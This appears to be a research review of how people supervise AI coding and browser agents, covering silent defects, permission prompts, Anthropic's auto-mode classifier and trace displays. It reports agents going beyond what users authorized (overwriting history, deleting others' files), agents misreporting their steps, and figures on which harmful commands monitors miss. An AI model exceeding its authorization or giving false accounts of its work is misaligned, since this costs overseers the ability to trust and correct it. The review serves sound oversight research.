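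In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, participants never obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect. They therefore failed most often at choosing a diagnostic test, and much less often at interpreting the result. They also had almost no cues that there was an error to find. The signs that experienced developers watch for would have been of little use, because the agent wasn't circling or breaking instructions and the supplied checks had passed.

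Participants who produced revealing evidence resolved 26 of 35 defects (74%), compared with 2 of 36 for everyone else. Someone who thinks of testing a refund has probably already understood the refund rule, which also makes the test result easier to interpret. These figures therefore don't show that giving people the right evidence would raise the success rate to 74%.

The middle stages are less certain than the final count because a participant who silently worked through what would happen to a refund might leave no sign of it in the records. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

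Counting checks alone would have given a much more favorable result, since 92% of cases included at least one extra check. The same problem affects studies of developers at work. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Testing rose slightly on all three measures. Reviews became faster and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents. These results are evidence against a general decline in effort, but they don't show whether the additional tests could have exposed the agents' errors.

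### Why a refund exposes the billing error

The billing task makes it easy to see what separates a diagnostic test from a generic one. The function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treats a refund like a cancellation and ignores it. With some invented amounts, the correct and faulty versions give these totals:

| Input | Correct total | Faulty total |
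|---|---|---|
| A €40 charge | €40 | €40 |
| A €40 charge and a cancelled €15 charge | €40 | €40 |
| A €40 charge and a €40 refund | €0 | €40 |

Rerunning an example that both versions handle correctly can't show whether the program handles refunds correctly, no matter how often the participant does it. The cancellation test is better chosen, because the requirements mention cancellations and a carelessly written program might well add them in. But this program handles cancellations properly, so the test can't distinguish it from a correct one.

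Any refund would expose the defect, but one equal to the charge is an especially good test because the correct total is obviously zero. With several charges and a partial refund, a participant would have to work out the correct total and might accept a plausible wrong one at a glance. Writing down the expected total before running the test would help, and might have allowed some of the five people who had the evidence in front of them to recognise it.

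*TinyMonOS* (2026) makes a similar recommendation based on a much larger project, an operating system written entirely by AI. In that project, 45 defects had silent symptoms such as wrong output or corrupted data. The paper concludes that a check must state the expected output and compare it with the actual output, because a check that only looks for error messages misses most defects. In one case, the code that stored data and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula, so the data came back intact. An error like that shows up only when the data reaches code that the agent didn't write, or when someone compares the data with an independently calculated value.

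Many participants left the testing to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work if the person knows what the tests cover, but tests that an agent writes and runs without supervision are weak evidence that its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. The rate fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed.

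The agent's work passed the hidden tests only slightly more often when its own final test had passed. Across attempts at the same stages, the rate was 52.9% when that test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. The agent first ran its test on the old code, to confirm that the test failed there, in only 7.2% of the cases examined. A supervisor can ask for this step, since a test that passes both before and after a change provides no evidence that the change did anything.

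One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did well on the tags task by asking what the supplied example left out. The example didn't test whether tags that differ only in capitalization would merge, so the participant tried it, and the code failed. When nothing looks wrong, comparing the requirements with what has already been tested is a simple way to find a diagnostic test.

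### Confidence, time and bodily signals

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 79% of the cases where they had missed or failed to fix the silent defect, they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved it (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second), so a supervisor's confidence is a poor reason to stop checking.

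Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the rest. Sixteen people resolved only one of the two silent defects, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between people were much less useful, because some people give higher ratings than others. A supervisor may therefore do better to ask "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure?". But participants gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a defect could itself make someone feel thorough.

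Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code and testing the fix, so the difference overstates how much longer they searched. Extra time also doesn't guarantee success. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-merging task and 6.1 on billing, but only one of 12 resolved the class-merging defect, compared with nine of 12 for billing.

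Typing patterns gave a clearer signal. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on unresolved ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two kinds of task. Software that treats constant typing as a sign of good supervision could easily rate worse supervision higher.

Eye movements were less reliable. Across all participants, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who had one success and one failure. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures. *AI Assisted Coding Registered Report* (2026) similarly found that the skin's electrical activity tracked programmers' performance when they worked without AI but not when they worked with it. Averages over a whole task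 could hide a brief moment of alarm, so measurements over shorter periods might still be useful.

### Python proficiency and experience with agents

Participants who rated their Python more highly caught more silent defects.

| Self-rated Python | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

This experiment complements Anthropic's study of expertise, in which the model that rated users' expertise counted their corrections as evidence of it. Here participants rated their own knowledge, presumably before starting, when they answered the other background questions, and the researchers chose the errors everyone would face. The link between knowledge and detection therefore can't be circular in the same way.

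However, the groups at either end are tiny. The beginners caught two of 12 defects (16.7%), so two more catches would have doubled their rate. The overall correlation was 0.34, barely large enough to be statistically significant in a sample of 36. Self-ratings are also a rough substitute for a Python test.

People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were no more thorough or successful at detecting defects than people who rarely did. The sample may have been too small to show a modest benefit, and short tasks with a cooperative agent gave experienced users little chance to apply what they know about agents getting stuck in loops or forgetting instructions. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that using agents a lot teaches people to find silent defects.

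### The improvement between rounds

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to resolve the defect.

| Stage | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Some extra check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Relevant check | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Revealing evidence | 41.7% | 57.1% |
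| Recognition | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Resolution | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people got better at targeting their checks and interpreting the results, but the evidence for better interpretation is stronger. People recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had revealing evidence in the first round, and in 19 of 20 in the second. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant, but those in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not.

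Participants may have improved because they had seen their first-round results, because they had practised with the interface, or because they had learned what kind of experiment they were in. One suspected "a trap in the questions" after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Expecting traps is a good strategy in an experiment full of them, but people may stop expecting them over weeks of ordinary work in which the agent is usually right. A comparison group that did both rounds without seeing any results would have helped to separate these explanations. Participants' confidence hardly changed between rounds (4.17, then 4.09).

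Differences between the two sets of tasks can't explain the rise, because people resolved 14 of 36 silent defects in one set and 14 of 35 in the other, and the sets swapped places between participants. The mix of individual tasks in each round is a bigger concern, because a few extra people meeting the silent billing defect in the second round would raise that round's average. The adjustment for tasks corrects for this only roughly, because there are only about a dozen cases for each task. Even ignoring this problem, a simple 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 46 percentage points. People probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

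### Alertness after a visible failure

A visible failure might make a supervisor check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when they completed a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success then relaxed them again. This would fit the research on automation complacency, but they describe their evidence as suggestive.

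The 11 cases come from just six people. One more catch would have doubled their rate, and there may have been one, because the overall total implies 14 catches after a visible failure, while the two groups add up to 13. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, so the comparison is partly between different defects. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but such small numbers make that adjustment shaky.

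Timing is another problem, because the six people with a correct task in between always met the silent defect last in the round, when they may have been tired or eager to finish. Everyone had also met a visible failure in the first round, and what they learned from it could have affected how they handled the second, even if they met the silent defect before the visible failure in that round.

The 9% is also too low for fading alertness alone to explain. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if alertness had simply worn off, detection should have fallen back to roughly that level. Chance, tiredness or harder defects probably account for much of the drop. Across all cases, detection was almost identical before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

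### Judging a single line of code

People also struggle when they have much less to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short, correct functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope developers can review assertions like these instead of the full program.

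The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether or not they were right. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one.

This study reports false alarms as well as hits, which allows an estimate of sensitivity. The hit rate of 49.0% and false-alarm rate of 26.1% give a $d'$ of about 0.6, which is low, since 0 would mean guessing. The programmers also tended to accept assertions. With the same sensitivity and no bias, their accuracy would have been about 62% on both correct and incorrect assertions. Part of the gap between their 74% accuracy on correct assertions and 49% on incorrect ones therefore reflects how much evidence they wanted before objecting, not a special difficulty with incorrect assertions.

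The worst case involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The bad assertion looked right but required the answer to repeat an item whenever the first list contained it twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it rejected it. Trying a list with a duplicate would have exposed the error.

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often used such counterexamples when they decided an assertion was wrong, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. If the assertion looked fine, they had less reason to try one. People in the agent experiment had a similar problem, because they needed a diagnostic test before anything seemed suspicious. When the programmers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

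Even exact written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy. Explanations that left out one of an assertion's conditions led to worse results than exact ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did. An agent's summary of its work can easily leave out an important condition in the same way.

Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that Python expertise predicted accuracy. Their sample was larger, which casts some doubt on the link found in the agent experiment. But both results could be right, since programming skill may help more with devising and running tests than with judging a single line. Use of language models didn't predict accuracy either. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer models would make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

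### The effort of checking

*When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a conference paper by Guangrui Fan and three colleagues, describes an experiment in which 60 people did three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompts. AI help made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload.

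The agent also gave participants output to verify. Fan and colleagues combined failures, rewriting, pauses, switching and the time before the code first compiled into an index of "verification load". Higher load statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. This doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue, because difficult code could increase both the checking and the fatigue. The experiment mostly covered a single session, so it can't show whether the strain builds up over weeks or whether people get used to it.

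Pauses count towards the burden in this index, while in the silent-defect experiment, people who caught the error spent more time not typing. Both results make sense if careful reading is useful but tiring. If so, a supervisor who checks ten agent tasks in a row might do worse on the tenth, though neither study tested this directly.

Supervisors may also find the strain hard to notice. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased programmers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of code length or experience, but the increase did not show up in workload questionnaires. The paper attributes the increase to programmers still having to understand the code while also managing the AI and comparing its answers with their own understanding.

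## An experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands in permission prompts, which ask the supervisor to approve an action before the agent takes it. Such commands should be easier to catch than a silent defect, because the prompt shows the action and the agent waits for an answer, while a silent defect gives almost no sign that anything is wrong.

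The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

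The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model called a classifier checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the complacency seen in the flight simulator, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approve prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so they may be more common in the late group, and Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the study chose when to swap the text. Fading attention also can't account for most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

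### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

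If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not 6. Those 116 commands were probably harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more like ordinary work.

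So having the same people answer the same prompts would add little as a second check. But a reviewer who saw only a few doubtful commands and had time to investigate them might do much better. Catching half of the 116 would bring detection to 94.5%.

People can also judge work that the classifier never examines. Auto mode approves most file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review them later. It would therefore let an agent change the expected date in a shop's test or write a function that ignores refunds. The classifier checks for dangerous actions, and most of the errors in the silent-defect experiment were harmless to run.

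### False alarms

A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so a fair comparison of people and software also needs their false-alarm rates. Anthropic's post on the experiment gives neither rate, but the company's March 2026 technical account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, has figures for an earlier version of the classifier.

That version received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's arguments couldn't influence the decision. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and erred towards blocking. The second reasoned about whatever the first had flagged.

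| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions blocked (10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions allowed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. The remaining false alarms cause little disruption, since the agent receives a notice and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

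The human false-alarm rate is harder to estimate. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, and if nearly all prompts concern sound commands, their false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. Combining 3% with the testers' hit rate gives a $d'$ of about 0.8. The classifier's hit rate of 89.0% and false-alarm rate of 0.4% give about 3.9. These figures are rough because the hits and false alarms come from different groups, but a lower threshold for flagging commands can't explain a gap this large. With a hit rate of 13.6%, people would match the classifier's sensitivity only if they rejected about one sound command in three million.

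### When the danger depends on what the user meant

The 17% miss rate is for actions in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

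In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested this kind of judgement on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which made it much harder. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark counts only the user's own files as permitted.

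Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%), so there was no clear evidence that it could tell them apart. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions with a statement of what the user had permitted. With the statement, the classifier allowed 8% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% of authorized ones, compared with 67% and 42% in a repeat run without it.

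Better judgement could hardly have prevented most of the original errors. Across the three products in the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. When the agents restarted the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

The 89% figure therefore applies to commands that look dangerous even to someone who doesn't know the user's private intentions. For other actions, a supervisor may contribute more by stating the limits at the start than by answering prompts later. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues derived the stated limits from the benchmark's answers, whereas a real supervisor will forget to mention some.

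### Why people approve dangerous actions

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign of habitual approval, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, since an attentive user would also approve about that many if nearly all the requests were safe.

Users' settings are better evidence that many find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

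*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt showed a command to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains, so reading the prompt more attentively wouldn't reveal the danger. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common kind of approval prompt is a raw command on a single line.

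People did much better in two smaller experiments, both of which recorded false alarms. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry, 34 of whom approved or denied every action in a simulated day of errands and travel. The table shows the results for ordinary prompts.

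| Experiment | Bad requests per person | Bad requests rejected | Sound requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

Bad requests were rarest in Anthropic's experiment, and people there rejected by far the smallest share of them, as automation complacency would predict. But the other two experiments don't fit that pattern, because bad requests were slightly rarer in Yan's than in the other, yet people rejected more of them. The three experiments also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity. For example, Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, so people didn't need to understand shell commands to see that the task didn't call for a pass.

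Missing information explains some of the errors. When Hossain and colleagues added the command's details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 32.5%. Rejections of sound requests rose from 8.3% to 12.5%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 39. Supervisors can spend that long on a dozen decisions a day, but not on hundreds.

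Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the remaining ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few for a habit to form, so showing fewer could still help over a long working day.

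### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

They might, because a plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in the terms the supervisor uses to think about it. A developer who asked for a corrected delivery date can see at once that a plan to convert the whole database is too much, even if they couldn't interpret the command to do it. Objecting at this stage also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet.

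However, the gap doesn't show that people judge plans well. A plan contains many choices, and a user who disagrees with any one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan contained 16 choices and users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans, even if they examined each choice no more closely than they examine a command. Rejecting a plan also often means asking for a revision, since the prompt's alternative to approval is to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds or thought of something to add.

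A randomized trial gives another reason for caution. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

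Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't an error. But the analysts contributed little judgement of their own. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A supervisor reviewing a plan could likewise reject an obviously unwanted step and still adopt the agent's view on everything less obvious. Writing down a preferred approach before reading the plan might help, although the trial didn't test this.

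### How far the results reach

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers usually do. They weren't working on their own projects, and someone who thinks a test environment is disposable may sensibly approve a command they would refuse on a company's live database. The testers may also have understood shell commands less well than the people who normally see these prompts. Anthropic's post calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them paid developers.

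Other features of the study may have made detection easier than usual. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and a planted command might look out of place beside the work in progress, whereas an agent's own dangerous command normally has some connection to the task. It is therefore unclear whether the rate for working developers would be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make auto mode the default, and published it to justify doing so. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company chose which commands to test and didn't list them in its post. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that a different selection could have given the classifier a much lower score. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of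 the harmful commands through. Willison prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a missed command can do less damage.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

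This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm whichever check they used. The flagging could also create a difference by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions but 250 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

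### The current default and what remains for the supervisor

Auto mode has spread since August. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, it is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Exceptions include sessions with an unsupported model and organizations that have turned auto mode off.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. The experiment gives little reason to think an ordinary permission prompt would lead users to review changes this way. A supervisor who wants to check every deployment could do it as a separate task, with the list of changes and the original request open.

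The supervisor also has to make sure the agent stops at the right moment. A message such as "wait until I review before deploying" makes the classifier block a deployment, but compaction can remove the message. A saved rule that requires a prompt for the deployment command, or forbids the command, doesn't depend on the conversation.

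## Displays and check-ins that help people find an agent's error

A supervisor who returns to a finished task may find a plausible answer with dozens of steps behind it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display of those steps helps people notice that the answer is wrong. Their final design made people somewhat faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

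The February 2026 paper is about Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser much as a person would. The agent's trace combines a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

In the first study, people ran several tasks at once with the original display. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, listing a website's tuna appetizers in five of 10, and calculating a family's savings from annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

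### Finding the first wrong step

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people review agents' work on five tasks each. People usually compared the final screenshot with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history, then checked each step from the beginning until they found the error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it did and what it actually did, as when an agent reported clicking 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July.

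The aquarium task shows how this works. In this invented trace, a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old plans four visits.

| Step | Agent's description | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the ticket page | The ticket page |
| 2 | Found the adult price, $40 | Adult, $40 |
| 3 | Found the child price, $30 | No child price; the page asks for a date first |
| 4 | Confirmed that two-year-olds enter free | Under 4, free |
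| 5 | Found the price of a family pass, $250 | Family pass, $250 |
| 6 | Calculated a saving of $190 | 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) − $250 = $190 |

The supervisor first lists what a correct answer needs, which here includes a price for each member of the family. Then they work forward from the last step they know to be right, checking whether the evidence supports the description of each step. Step 3 is the first to fail this check. To diagnose the problem, the supervisor enters a date on the aquarium's site and reads the child price. If it is $20, the family would save only $150, and the agent has to redo the calculation.

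Someone who checks only the arithmetic in step 6 will find nothing wrong. Participants in the final aquarium-style study often checked only the sums, or whether screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

If an error remains visible in every later step, as a wrong travel date might, a supervisor can find it faster by repeatedly checking the middle step and narrowing the search to the half where the error began. This takes about four checks for 16 steps. It would fail here because steps 4 and 5 look fine.

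A full record includes the evidence against step 3, but that evidence may be one screenshot among dozens, with a description that reads like all the others. A summary such as "compared daily tickets with a family pass" leaves the evidence out. An agent that writes its own summary may also repeat its false claim that it found the price. The 12 experienced users whom Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* distrusted agents' summaries for this reason and preferred records of observable actions.

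Software that flags suspicious steps can produce many false alarms. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tested a tool that checks a model's written reasoning. The tool sometimes misjudged a few early steps and then flagged many later ones as a result, which accounted for 44% of its false alarms. The tool's display helps people trace a run of flags back to the step where it began. Subtle logical errors still took longer to find and sometimes required domain knowledge.

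### Three ways to shorten the record

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays and kept the full trace available. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

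| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible series of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one correctly. The specification drew attention to the result, and one participant valued it for showing what the agent had failed to find.

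However, each display came with different tasks, so the ranking could partly reflect which errors were easier to spot. People also took the longest with the specification and went back to the full trace more often when using it.

### Faster and more confident, with no more errors caught

The final study built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took people to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

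| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. The paper doesn't state these counts, but they follow from its percentages and average confidence ratings.

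The gain in speed is also uncertain. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, but the 95% interval for this effect includes zero. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people using the new display were more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23).

The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and ticked every requirement that the agent claimed in its trace to have met, so a false claim could get a reassuring tick. However, many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. People would probably do this less often in everyday use.

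Displays seem more helpful in studies that tell people what to look for. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people questions about agents' traces, such as how an agent had spent its time. People took 90 seconds per question with a new display and 145 with an older one. Their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, partly because one score with the older display was only 50%. The quiz included guidance on where to find the information, so the study measured how well people looked things up. A supervisor who doesn't suspect an error won't know what to look up.

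### Choosing when the agent should stop

Zhou and colleagues also studied whether people should check an agent's work partway through. Suppose each step has the same probability $p$ of being right, and one error spoils everything after it. If a person checks after $n$ steps, a simplified version of the paper's formula for the expected time spent on checking and repair is

$$c + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{m-1}(1-p)\left[md + (n-m+1)r\right],$$

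where $m$ is the first wrong step, $c$ is the time to check the result, $d$ is the time to inspect one step while searching for the error, and $r$ is the time the agent needs to redo one step. The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, which doesn't depend on when the check happens.

One of the study's tasks was a cooking game with 16 steps. The agent had a 93% chance of success at each step, and redoing a step took 10 seconds. With one check at the end, the agent would spend an average of about 69 seconds redoing work. An extra check after step 8 would cut this to about 43 seconds, ignoring new errors during the redo. The extra check therefore saves time if it takes less than 26 seconds, and even a slightly longer one could save time overall by shortening the search for the error.

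In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks scheduled by the full model cut the average time to finish a task correctly from 265 seconds to 229. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the participants, 81% preferred having the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

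The experiment shows that timely checks save time, but not that they help people recognise more errors. The model assumes that a check reveals whether the work is correct and that everything before an approved step is correct too. So a supervisor who approves a wrong step will start the next search too late in the trace. In the earlier observations of eight people, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In three of those trials, all in the cooking game, people saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

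### Hedwig and check-ins that adapt to the developer

Check-ins on a fixed schedule don't reflect how much a particular developer trusts an agent with a particular file. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts its check-ins based on the developer's past decisions. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years.

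| Leading concern | Respondents (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Subtle bugs that pass review | 13 |
| Losing their own understanding of the code | 12 |
| Security weaknesses | 10 |
| Outdated or incorrect context | 9 |

Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences don't show which schedule catches the most bugs.

Some evidence supports the worry about understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's changes file by file understood the code better than those who accepted edits automatically, but not as well as people who used a chatbot. The people who chose to review each file may have been more careful already, so reviewing may not account for their whole advantage over those who accepted edits automatically.

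Hedwig, published in May 2026, separates hard limits from preferences. A rule such as "never write to this folder" always applies. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and the developer's past approvals and refusals. In the paper's example, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead with a note for later inspection. Below 0.20, the agent stops to ask the developer and explains why it is asking. The model updates after each decision, and a developer can withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest.

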